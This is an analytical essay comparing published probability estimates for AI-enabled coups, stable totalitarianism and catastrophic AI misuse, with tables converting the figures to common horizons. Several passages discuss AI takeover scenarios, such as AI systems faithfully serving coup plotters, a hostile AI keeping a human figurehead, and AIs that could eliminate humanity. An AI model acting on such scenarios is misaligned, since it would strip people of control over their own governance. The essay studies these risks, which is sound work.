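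Davidson lists several signs of whether the danger is growing, including how far the leading companies' AI is ahead of everyone else's, how much of the army and government AI runs, and how much outsiders know about how AI is used. Mills reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing keeping their strongest models for internal use. Doing so would widen the gap between their AI and everyone else's, and outsiders would probably know less about how it is used.

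### Few other numbers

Other work on AI-enabled coups mostly describes how they could happen rather than how likely they are. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, which draws largely on the report by Davidson and colleagues, sets out routes for AI developers, military leaders and politicians without estimating the chance of any of them. The broader surveys do not estimate the chance of an AI-enabled coup either. The MIT study's 18% for power centralization seems to be mainly about wealth and market power, and LEAP's forecast of democratic backsliding does not require AI to play any part. There is therefore no independent estimate of the same event to compare with Davidson's guess.

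### Tyranny for a thousand years

The older estimates come from people asking whether a tyranny could last. In a 2008 book chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He also quoted this figure on Econlib (2008). A totalitarian government demands the complete subservience of its people, so an ordinary dictatorship would not count.

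80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes the rest of Caplan's passage, which gives four conditional estimates:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Screening for genes that affect personality becomes cheap, and parents are free to choose | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

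None of the conditions mentions AI. Caplan's main worry is political unification, which makes a 250-fold difference between the first row and the last. For the overall figure to be 5%, Caplan must have given a single world state at most a one-in-five chance. According to an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile, Caplan thinks unity is so dangerous because past totalitarian regimes ended when foreign armies defeated them, or when a dictator's successors saw freer countries doing better and relaxed their rule. A world government would have no foreign enemies or freer neighbours. Caplan also fears that a threat such as an engineered pandemic could drive countries into a union built on mass surveillance, in which case protection against misuse would increase the risk of tyranny.

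Later accounts of Caplan's 5% estimate omit details that change its meaning. The earlier version of the profile presents it as the chance of "perpetual" totalitarianism, though Caplan's estimate was for totalitarianism lasting at least a thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%" and adds that others have gone as high as 5%, presumably meaning Caplan, but doesn't mention that his estimate covers the next thousand years. At a constant rate, that would be only about 0.5% per century.

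In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chances that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years, but he gives no separate number for lasting tyranny. As Aird points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, dystopian scenarios share a single estimate of 1 in 50 with four other items: nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Ord's figure for dystopia is therefore less than 2%. An equal split would make it 0.4%, but Aird suspects that dystopia is one of the larger items. Ord also warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

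Ord defines an unrecoverable dystopia as a society that destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, however long that society lasts. Rulers impose only one of his three types, so the 2% estimate covers more than tyranny.

The 2% figure may also leave out some AI-enabled tyranny, which could belong under Ord's 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord explains the 1 in 10 as a 50% chance that someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity this century, followed by a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. Aird could not tell whether this includes scenarios where AI faithfully serves a power-hungry owner. If it does, Ord's total for tyranny could be well above 2%.

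The 80,000 Hours profile has the only one of these older estimates that comes with its arithmetic and is specifically about new technology. Its author, Stephen Clare, gives a 25% chance that AI and other technologies make permanent rule technically possible within roughly the next century, a 25% chance that someone then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.3%

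Davidson's estimate has a similar structure, so a comparison shows where the two differ:

| Step | Davidson, coup in the United States | 80,000 Hours, stable totalitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions are in place | about 63% (implied) | 25% |
| Someone tries | 40% | 25% |
| The attempt succeeds | 40% | 5% |
| **Result** | **10%** | **0.3%** |

The two estimates differ most in the third step, where they define success differently. Davidson's requires a plotter to take over one country, whereas Clare's requires a regime to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals and then keep power for millennia. No totalitarian regime has yet lasted more than about 80 years, and the Nazis lasted 12. Both estimates could be right. If every lasting tyranny began with an AI-enabled coup in the United States, the estimates would imply that about one such coup in 32 leads to a lasting tyranny.

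Clare's second step looks too low. The profile itself describes rulers who tried to live for ever, from Chinese emperors who drank elixirs to a president of Kazakhstan who turned to state-funded research. V-Dem, an institute that studies democracy, classes about half the world's countries as autocracies. If the technology for permanent rule existed, it would be surprising if nobody tried to use it within a century. Raising that step to 75% would triple the result to 0.9%. The 5% chance of success is harder to judge. Clare chose a low number partly because the rest of the world would have strong reasons to resist.

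In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus doubts that the rest of the world would resist so firmly. Autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s, and autocracies today control perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the world economy. Althaus estimates that there is perhaps a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controls a substantial part of the future and causes suffering on an enormous scale.

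Althaus was responding to an estimate of about 1 in 30,000, which he attributes to Clare's article for 80,000 Hours, *Stable totalitarianism*. The article now gives about 1 in 330, or 0.3%. It was most likely revised, since it mentions that feedback had already led to changes. The remaining difference between Althaus's and Clare's estimates is partly because they seem to count different outcomes. Althaus's definition could include a regime that controlled one large country forever while free countries survived elsewhere. *Stable totalitarianism* lists this as one form of stable totalitarianism and suggests that control of a single great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. But the last step in Clare's estimate requires a decisive advantage over rivals, so the 0.3% appears to exclude that case.

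## How do researchers who have weighed both risks rank them?

80,000 Hours and Amodei both rank power concentration above misuse, but neither gives a probability for either risk. Scott Alexander gives a 30% probability to a group of disasters that includes both a lasting tyranny and an engineered plague, so we can't tell which of the two he thinks is more likely. Any ranking also depends on how bad it would be to live under a ruler no one could remove, and opinions on that differ sharply.

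### Where 80,000 Hours lists each risk

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added a profile of AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). It now lists extreme power concentration among its "core problems" and catastrophic AI misuse among its "emerging priorities", next to topics such as space governance and the moral status of digital minds. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives the use of AI to concentrate power and humans losing control of AI systems as its two examples of the highest-ranked AI risks.

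The gap between the two risks is smaller than these labels suggest. Misuse ranks lower partly because its most dangerous form, pandemics created with AI's help, falls under a separate core entry on engineered pandemics. Biological weapons are also the main worry in 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, and the rest of that profile is mostly about cyberattacks and weapons that nobody has invented yet. 80,000 Hours thinks a cyberattack is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence unless it leads to something else, such as a nuclear launch. For unknown weapons, it cites Ord's 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen man-made dangers will cause an existential catastrophe by 2120, an estimate that is not specific to AI.

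The list is a priority ranking, so it also depends on how neglected and how solvable each problem is. 80,000 Hours estimates that $1–2 billion a year is spent on preventing engineered pandemics. It knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working on AI-enabled power concentration and, as of September 2025, one public grant programme for it, worth $4 million.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that pandemics get $1.5 billion a year and power concentration gets $15 million, and that a 1% increase in spending would prevent the same share of the expected harm from each. The increase would cost $15 million for pandemics and $150,000 for power concentration. Even if power concentration had only a fiftieth of the expected harm, a dollar spent on it would do twice as much good, so it should rank higher.

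Solvability explains less of the ranking. 80,000 Hours says it is too early to know what works against power concentration, and that badly executed plans could backfire. It advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly. It also labels its profile of power concentration "exploratory" and its profile of misuse "medium-depth", so it has investigated the higher-ranked risk less thoroughly.

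Neither profile gives an overall probability. In its power concentration profile, 80,000 Hours calls some of the causes, including AI replacing human workers, "decently likely". It considers the overall chance high enough to be very concerning but far from certain. Clare's 0.3% estimate, also made for 80,000 Hours, is for a much narrower event, in which a regime keeps power for millennia.

Unlike most estimates, the misuse profile states its assumption about who will control AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction. 80,000 Hours thinks large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China probably will, which makes terrorists and rogue states less likely than others to get it. Terrorists might still steal, jailbreak or download a model, but the profile gives a lot of space to states, and cites the organisation's estimate of a 1 in 3 chance of a war between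 great powers before 2050. A government that used AI-designed weapons in such a war would also be committing catastrophic misuse.

The ranking also depends on values. 80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations, which makes anything that could lock in one group's rule more important. It says AI risks and biological risks would plausibly still rank highest for someone who cared only about people alive today and expected artificial general intelligence by 2030, but it doesn't say which would come first. It is also "pretty sure" that its ordering is wrong in at least some ways.

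The ranking should not count as independent support for Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of a coup in the United States. 80,000 Hours credits its profile of power concentration to Rose Hadshar, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson and Finnveden, and it draws on advice from Forethought, where Davidson works. The people involved may well be right, but they have read and commented on each other's work.

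### Could concentrated power prevent misuse?

Hadshar takes seriously the argument that power concentration would make the world safer in some respects. If only one actor had access to dangerous AI capabilities, terrorists could not use them to build a bioweapon. A developer without competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety. If all power ended up in one country, it would have no other great power to fight. On this view, the harm from concentration must be weighed against the disasters it would prevent.

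Her main reply is that dictatorship is not the only way to prevent those disasters. Regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could reduce the risk of misuse while leaving power spread out. She also distinguishes a world where one group already has all the power from the struggle to get there. As the power at stake grew, contenders would have more to lose by coming second and might take bigger risks, including with untested AI or new weapons. 80,000 Hours concludes that the overall effect of power concentration on other AI risks is unclear.

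The argument is most convincing for lone attackers, who would need somebody to give or sell them access. Even for them, the monopoly would have to be nearly complete, with no comparable model free to download. The argument is much less convincing for misuse by states, because a monopoly on AI-designed weapons keeps them from everyone except the monopolist, who may be the one most willing to use them.

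Measures against one kind of takeover can make another easier. Hadshar gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which would make it harder for an executive to seize power but could make it easier for officials.

### Amodei's ordering

Amodei is unusually direct in ranking the use of AI to seize power as a greater worry than its use for destruction by individuals and small groups. His essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered in January, has a section on each risk. He opens the one on seizing power by saying that we should worry about it too, "likely substantially more so".

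He explains in a footnote why he fears different people in each case. Seizing power requires becoming stronger than everyone else combined, so the dangerous actors are those who are already powerful or who have the best AI. Destruction can be much easier to cause than to prevent, so even weak actors, who are far more numerous, can cause it. The footnote doesn't give a reason for considering one threat worse.

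This seems to be because Amodei sees no defence against a country with far better AI. Drones can fight drones, and better security can resist hacking, but only if the defender's AI is about as good. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a leader could pull steadily further ahead. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter such a country, since its AI might find the submarines that carry them or disable the satellites that warn of a launch. A balance of power between several AI-armed autocracies would not help their people either, because each government could still crush dissent.

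However, Amodei's categories favour ranking power above misuse. He puts attacks by governments in his section on power, so the misuse section leaves out the attackers with the most resources. The power section also includes foreign conquest and existing dictatorships gaining more control, as well as coups. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. Someone who considers that outcome close to certain could worry more about power than about misuse, even if they think an engineered plague is more likely than a coup in a democracy.

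Amodei also ranks the threats to freedom by severity, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. Davidson's 10% estimate, by contrast, focuses on the executives of AI companies. Amodei, who is one of those executives, acknowledges that this is awkward for him to discuss. He argues that companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and that much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. His ranking suits Anthropic, which supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies and lobbies for keeping advanced chips out of China. This doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason to check it against the arguments of people without such interests.

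He is very worried about misuse. He thinks a biological attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack over a few years, potentially killing millions. Part of his evidence is Anthropic's own measurements, which suggested that by mid-2025 AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Active Site's small experiment with models from about the same time found no such benefit.

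The essay gives no probability for either risk, and Amodei says he does not mean to suggest that they are even likely, so his ordering reflects how much each one concerns him. He also thinks the dangers interact, and warns that an overreaction to the threat of bioterrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

### Alexander's 30%

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander defines a point of no return, after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given how much effort companies now put into safety, he estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not eliminate humanity, he gives an additional 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential.

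Treating the 20% as the chance that AI does eliminate humanity, the second estimate applies to the remaining 80% of futures:

0.8 × 30% = 24%

That would make the total chance of permanent loss 44%. Alexander normally puts his chance of doom at 20%, so that figure apparently excludes most or all of the other 24 points.

The 30% covers AI systems whose goals are partly wrong, AI that faithfully serves a regime with abhorrent values, a bioweapon that kills everyone, and nuclear war. Alexander does not divide it between them. Both of these invented divisions would fit:

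| Cause of the permanent loss | One possible division | Another |
|---|---|---|
| AI with partly wrong goals | 20% | 8% |
| A regime with abhorrent values | 2% | 15% |
| A bioweapon that kills everyone | 5% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 3% | 5% |
| **Total** | **30%** | **30%** |

The bioweapon is more than twice as likely as the regime under the first division, but the regime is more than seven times as likely under the second.

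Even the true division of the 30% would not show how likely he thinks a coup or a mass attack is. He thinks most successful coups would turn out tolerably, so only the worst would count. If he gave a coup a 20% chance and thought one in ten would lead to a permanently terrible regime, coups would contribute two percentage points. Likewise, an engineered virus that killed 50 million people would count only if it permanently damaged humanity's prospects.

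Alexander doubts that a company could stage a coup, because its chief executive would need help from the staff who train the AI and from security staff who ought to notice unauthorised changes to its values. He compares this to a hospital executive persuading doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. Such conspiracies are possible but rare and difficult. He finds a government coup more frightening, though he thinks the American public would have many chances to discover and prevent one.

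The hospital comparison works well for a company that still depends on human staff, but less well for the case that most worries Davidson and colleagues, in which an executive has already replaced those staff with AI systems. A hospital would be much easier to corrupt if its doctors were all machines that obeyed its executive.

Alexander is also fairly optimistic about bioweapons. He expects companies to train their own models very heavily against helping with them. He expects governments to ban freely downloadable models after the first warning shot, a disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about AI as much as the 11 September attacks frightened them about terrorism. He thinks these models may become too expensive to produce even before then. But he gives only a 50% chance that any warning shot will come before the point of no return.

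Elsewhere in the essay, Alexander imagines a 30-year pause in AI development and estimates a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with bioweapons during it, a 5% chance that it does so with nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance of a gradual social collapse. He calls these "fake numbers". Because AI progress would be on hold, the bioweapons figure is mainly an estimate of the danger from biotechnology. He gives no matching figure for dictatorship.

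In the same passage, Alexander describes dictatorship as a "sub-existential" catastrophe. So he seems to regard an extreme biological attack as worse than a typical dictatorship, whichever he thinks is more likely. This reverses Amodei's emphasis, and it depends heavily on what kind of ruler Alexander expects.

### How bad would a secure ruler be?

Hadshar expects concentrated power to be very harmful, partly because people willing to seize power will probably have other bad traits, and because a secure ruler has no incentive to care about anyone else. The Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Even a kind ruler could do lasting damage by imposing one set of values. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

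Alexander also assumes a ruler whom nobody can remove, but is much more hopeful. He argues that dictators torture dissidents and censor newspapers mostly because they fear losing power. A completely secure dictator, in a world where AI had made everything abundant, would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people are not that sadistic. If humanity later spread to other stars, most people would live too far away for the dictator to control. Hadshar considers similar arguments about abundance and security in the 80,000 Hours profile and does not find them particularly compelling.

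The hopeful argument has several weak points. It applies only once the ruler is secure, and until then he has the usual reasons for repression. It also relies on what most people are like, but people who stage coups are not a random sample. Amodei points out that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that those people often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be. AI systems might have no such limits, so even a moderately cruel ruler could do more damage than before. A dictator could also send loyal AI systems along with the settlers, so distance might not weaken his control.

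One commenter on Hadshar's forum post, *New 80k problem profile*, is more optimistic still and doubts that even a careless humanity would face much danger from power concentration. The commenter argues that people gain less and less from each extra luxury. An owner of whole galaxies would soon run out of selfish uses for them, so even a weak concern for others would decide what happened to the rest. The commenter adds that preventing terrible suffering would take only a small share of those resources.

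A participant in a discussion of another article, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, suggests why this may not follow. In one common economic model, each tenfold increase in wealth brings the same gain in satisfaction, so each extra dollar adds less but always adds something. People in rich countries already have far more than they need to survive, yet most still want more and give little to strangers. A ruler with an enormous fortune might therefore give away a tiny fraction of it, which could make everyone comfortable, or might not give even that.

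Hadshar admits that it is hard to say exactly why concentration is bad, and relies mostly on common sense and a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor. Some people have told Hadshar that any dictator would eventually reflect on morality and do good, and others that a lone dictator might never do so and would waste most of the future's value. Severity estimates for power concentration depend on this kind of speculation much more than estimates for an epidemic do, because epidemic death tolls at least have historical parallels.

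One extreme case of misuse that Amodei discusses is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. In 2024 a group of scientists warned that mirror bacteria might be possible within one to a few decades. Existing organisms might be unable to digest the bacteria, which in the worst case could spread until they had destroyed all other life. An attack with such an organism would be worse than almost any dictatorship, but an attack that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive and able to recover.

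### A tenth as bad as an AI takeover?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson compares the harm from a human seizure of power with the harm from an AI takeover. Davidson expects future AI systems to have better values, by human standards, than the average person, but is much less certain about AI values. That uncertainty matters because anyone who seizes power probably has much worse values than usual, and the more varied a group is, the worse its worst members tend to be.

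To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose human values average 0 on some scale with a standard deviation of 1, AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and only those who score below −2 try to take over. The humans who try would score about −2.4 on average and the AI systems about −3.6. Although AI values are better on average in this example, an AI takeover is worse. Davidson's title allows for the opposite result, and one reader of the forum version, though very uncertain, thought the arguments in the text favoured human rule.

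Other readers argued that extinction should decide the ranking. They said that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, since most of what people want, such as love or fear, has to come from other people. They added that a terrible regime might end one day as long as some humans survive. One participant objected that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and without that need he might have killed more than 95% of humanity and replaced them with AI companions he preferred. The reply was that even this would be far better than extinction, because the survivors' descendants could still recover.

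The report by Davidson and colleagues prompted a related dispute when it was announced on a forum. They had argued that preventing coups would be a strong choice even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. One commenter replied that, under that assumption, a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen. The commenter reasoned that if it ended the race to build AI, it would lose a tenth of the future's value but remove the risk of losing nearly all of it, which would be worthwhile to anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10%.

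That conclusion holds only if a coup would prevent an AI takeover, which several replies questioned. Plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power on their behalf, and could not easily have humans supervise the systems because most humans would oppose the plot. If the systems then handed power to the plotters, they were probably trustworthy already, and an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup. The coup would then mostly replace futures in which nobody took over.

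Another participant thought the danger of AI takeover would remain high even after a successful coup. Other countries might still be racing, and a hostile AI could keep a human figurehead for as long as that was useful. A world that had failed to prevent coups would probably also have neglected the safety tests and computer security that protect against AI takeover. These replies seriously weaken the commenter's argument, though less so if the country where the coup happened were far enough ahead to end the international race.

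The participants agreed that some measures could lower the risk of one kind of takeover and raise the risk of the other. According to a reply defending the report, merging AI development into one central project would probably make human takeover more likely and AI takeover less likely. Most other measures, including audits for hidden loyalties and protection against tampering with models, should help against both.

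The same reasoning applies to misuse. If a dictator's monopoly on AI prevented an attack that would otherwise have killed most of humanity, that would offset some of the dictatorship's harm. But an attempted coup could make such an attack more likely, for example if the plotters removed a model's safeguards and someone stole it. 80,000 Hours, Amodei and Alexander have not published estimates of the size of either effect.

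## Can the published numbers be put on one scale?

Some of the estimates can be put on a common yearly scale. A formula converts one time horizon into another if the risk stays constant, and a conditional estimate becomes an overall one once someone supplies the chance of the condition. The estimates still describe different events, such as a coup and an epidemic, so comparing their expected harm also depends on how bad each event would be. On the MIT study's figures, power concentration has the larger expected harm if it is more than about 1.17 times as bad as misuse. With other pairs of estimates, the required ratio ranges from 0.86 to about 100.

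| Source | Date | Event | Severity threshold | Horizon | Condition | Respondents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Sept–Nov 2025 | Harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent | 5 years | Business as usual | Up to 84 experts, mean | 21% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Sept–Nov 2025 | Harm from power centralization | The same, or authoritarian lock-in | 5 years | Business as usual | Up to 80 experts, mean | 18% |
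| Williams and colleagues | 2025 | Human-caused epidemic | Over 100,000 deaths | 1 year (2028) | None | 46 experts, median | 0.3% |
| Williams and colleagues | 2025 | Human-caused epidemic | Over 100,000 deaths | 1 year (2028) | AI matches top virologists on a test | 46 experts, median | 1.5% |
| Halstead and Righetti | 2025–26 | Destructive computer worm | $10 billion | 1 year (2026) | Capable AI model, free to download | Security experts, median | 41% |
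| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe | A tenth of humanity dead | To 2050 | Rapid AI progress | Expert panel, median | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | May–June 2026 | Four or more of the top ten economies authoritarian | 4 or less on a democracy index | In 2040 | Rapid AI progress | Expert panel, median | about 25% |
| Davidson, Future of Life Institute interview | July 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States | Control of one state | 30 years | None | One researcher | 10% |
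| Clare, 80,000 Hours | Undated | Stable totalitarianism | Rule lasting millennia | About a century | None | One author | 0.3% |
| Caplan | 2008 | World totalitarian government | Rule lasting 1,000 years | 1,000 years | None | One author | 5% |
| Alexander, *My AI Opinions* | 2026 | Tyranny, bioweapon, nuclear war or flawed AI | Permanent loss of human potential | None given | The first AIs able to eliminate humanity do not do so | One author | 30% |

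The two MIT estimates are the only ones that cover different risks using the same time horizon, condition and scale of harm. The other misuse estimates are mostly in deaths or dollars, while the other power estimates mostly describe who governs. Geographic scope also differs, since the epidemic estimates include outbreaks that start anywhere and Davidson's coup estimate covers only the United States.

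The dates of the estimates probably matter less. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale that places electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. A shift of that size would not explain why one estimate is 18% and another 0.3%.

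### From one horizon to another

If the risk is the same every year, an estimate *p* over *n* years implies a yearly risk of:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

The MIT study's estimate of a 21% chance of catastrophe over five years implies a 79% chance of avoiding it. If the risk is the same each year, the yearly chance of avoiding catastrophe is the fifth root of 79%, or about 95.4%, so the yearly risk is about 4.6%. Dividing 21% by five gives 4.2%, which is too low, because a 4.2% yearly risk comes to only 19.3% over five years.

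The same formula also works in reverse. The last column below shows what each yearly risk would become over Davidson's 30 years.

| Estimate | Original horizon | Yearly | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks, 21% | 5 years | 4.6% | 76% |
| Power centralization, 18% | 5 years | 3.9% | 70% |
| Human-caused epidemic, 0.3% | 1 year | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| Coup in the United States, 10% | 30 years | 0.35% | 10% |
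| World totalitarian government, 5% | 1,000 years | 0.005% | 0.15% |
| Stable totalitarianism, 0.3% | about 100 years | 0.003% | 0.09% |

The MIT experts never gave a 30-year forecast, and many of them would surely reject the 76% and 70%. The comparison is still useful because the original estimates cover different periods. Davidson's 10% for a coup seems close to the MIT study's 18% for power centralization, but the gap is sevenfold when both cover the same period. The most likely explanation is that the MIT category covers far more than coups.

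A constant yearly risk is a doubtful assumption for AI because the technology, the defences and the number of people with access all change. If attackers gain a new ability before defenders respond, the risk could jump and then fall. Davidson expects the risk of coups to follow a similar pattern.

Two invented patterns show how much the timing of the risk matters. In the first, the yearly risk of a coup is 0.05% for ten years, 0.95% for the next ten and 0.05% for the last ten. In the second, the ten years at 0.95% come at the start. Both give 10% over 30 years, but the risk over the next five years is 0.25% in the first pattern and 4.7% in the second. A constant rate would give 1.7%. So even if Davidson's 30-year estimate were exactly right, we could not reliably convert it into a five-year figure to compare with the MIT study's estimates.

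LEAP asked about several dates, which makes it possible to see how its experts expect the risk to change. For an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, their answers imply cumulative chances of about 16% by 2031, 31% by 2035 and 62% by 2050. The yearly risk in each period, assuming that the event has not already happened, is then roughly:

- 3% up to the end of 2031
- 5% from 2032 to 2035
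- 4% from 2036 to 2050

A constant 3.9% would be a tolerable approximation for this event, but a constant rate would be a worse fit for the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability, under rapid progress, of 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Of the 95% of futures without a catastrophe by 2050, about one in 19 would have one in the following 50 years, or about 0.1% a year, half the rate before 2050. Under slow progress, the implied yearly risk rises from about 0.02% before 2030 to 0.05% over the next two decades, then falls back to 0.02%. These figures come from subtracting one median from another, so they show only the rough pattern.

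Two estimates in the main table cannot be converted to yearly probabilities. One is LEAP's 25% forecast of authoritarianism, which concerns the state of the world in 2040. A country that became authoritarian in 2032 and recovered by 2038 would not count, so the 25% is not the chance of a country becoming authoritarian at some point before 2040.

The period that Alexander's 30% covers depends on when AI passes the point at which humans could no longer stop it. In *My AI Opinions*, his most likely scenario puts this around the late 2030s or early 2040s, but he also gives a one-in-four chance that it comes more than 50 years after AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs. The 30% could therefore cover fifteen years or most of a century.

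### Removing the condition

A weighted average, like the one for Vera's two events, turns LEAP's conditional estimates into an overall probability, but it needs a chance for each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups how likely each of three such scenarios was to be the best match for reality. The average answers were:

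| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% (implied) | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Suppose that moderate progress would put the chance of the larger catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, between LEAP's medians for slow and rapid progress. With the economists' chances, the overall probability is:

0.386 × 1% + 0.474 × 2% + 0.14 × 5% = 2.0%

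This total happens to equal the 2% that LEAP's experts gave with no condition. The match proves little, because the figure for moderate progress is an assumption. Changing that figure to 1% would make the total 1.6%, and changing it to 5% would make the total 3.5%.

Someone might reasonably give rapid progress a much higher chance than these groups did, because they answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and Todd's comparison found that LEAP's experts had been underestimating progress. With a 50% chance of rapid progress and 25% for each of the other two scenarios, the overall risk is about 3.3%. Disagreement about the pace of AI therefore changes this estimate by less than a factor of two.

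The forecast of authoritarianism is harder to convert because the 25% covers only the rapid scenario, and the overall probability also depends on the other scenarios. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, the rapid scenario contributes 3.5 percentage points. The overall probability would be 3.5% if the chance of four or more authoritarian economies were zero in the other scenarios, 12.1% if it were 10%, and 25% if AI progress made no difference.

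The worm estimate has the same difficulty. If there is a 10% chance that a sufficiently capable model is free to download, and Halstead and Righetti's baseline of about 12% applies otherwise, the overall risk is about 15%. If that chance is 50%, the overall risk is about 27%. There are more than two possibilities, since a capable model could also exist with restricted access, as Mythos did.

Even the LEAP conversion combines numbers that aren't quite compatible. Karger and colleagues told respondents to choose the scenario that was the best overall match, so the probability of the slow scenario includes futures with less progress than it describes. All three scenarios stop at 2030, so a future in which rapid progress arrived in 2033 would also fall under one of the two scenarios other than the rapid one. The calculation could therefore count a catastrophe caused by AI developed in the 2030s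 under the slow scenario.

Even if forecasters agreed on how fast AI will progress, their estimates might still differ widely. Karger and colleagues found that their experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mostly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different beliefs about when it would arrive. The study did not cover attacks or coups, but there is no obvious reason to expect more agreement about those.

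### Different amounts of harm

Unlike a horizon, a threshold can't be converted without knowing how quickly probability falls as harm increases. This problem arises in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which compares the MIT study's results with earlier forecasting tournaments. It reports that those tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for catastrophes that killed 800 million people, compared with a million in the MIT study. The MIT study's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is 60 times the highest of those estimates, and some of that gap must come from the difference in thresholds.

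LEAP's two thresholds allow a rough conversion if we assume that the probability falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in deaths. It would have to fall by 38% each time to go from 62% at 50 deaths to 2% at about 800 million. An event that killed a million people would then have about an 8% chance by 2050, or 0.34% a year.

That is less than a tenth of the MIT study's yearly figure for weapons and cyberattacks alone. But the steady fall in probability is a guess. If most of the 62% comes from local accidents with no chance of spreading, the probability could drop steeply after a few thousand deaths. In that case, 3% for a million deaths would fit the two published figures just as well. The 62% also includes events that cost $100 billion and kill nobody, which a calculation based on deaths cannot handle properly.

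Political harm has no count to interpolate, so the scale published by MIT FutureTech treats political outcomes as equivalent to numbers of deaths. On that scale, Davidson's coup would normally be severe, and Clare's stable totalitarianism would be catastrophic. The scale is workable for sorting outcomes, but using it means accepting the organisers' judgment about how many deaths the loss of a democracy is equivalent to.

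### Cases that belong to both risks

Some writers treat power concentration as a kind of misuse, so an estimate of misuse in their sense already includes it. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin counts as misuse any existential risk that comes from human decisions about very powerful AI, including war and totalitarian takeover, but not risk from AI acting against its operators.

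Martin sorts disasters by how they end. Human extinction in an AI-driven war counts as "war". Extinction caused by AI-made weapons in some other setting counts as "decay", as does a collapse because the spread of AI has left civilisation too fragile to survive. A permanent and obviously horrible social order counts as "totalitarianism". A permanent order that is not obviously horrible goes into a category for futures that lose much of their potential value.

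Martin's examples of decay include both terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons and AdvanTech, a fictional company that uses its lead in AI to crush competitors, manipulate the media and escape regulation. Many people would call the terrorists a misuse risk and AdvanTech a power concentration risk. Martin rates totalitarianism as less plausible than war and considers war the biggest threat overall. However, these ratings are first impressions on rough scales, and neither totalitarianism nor war corresponds to catastrophic misuse as most surveys use the term.

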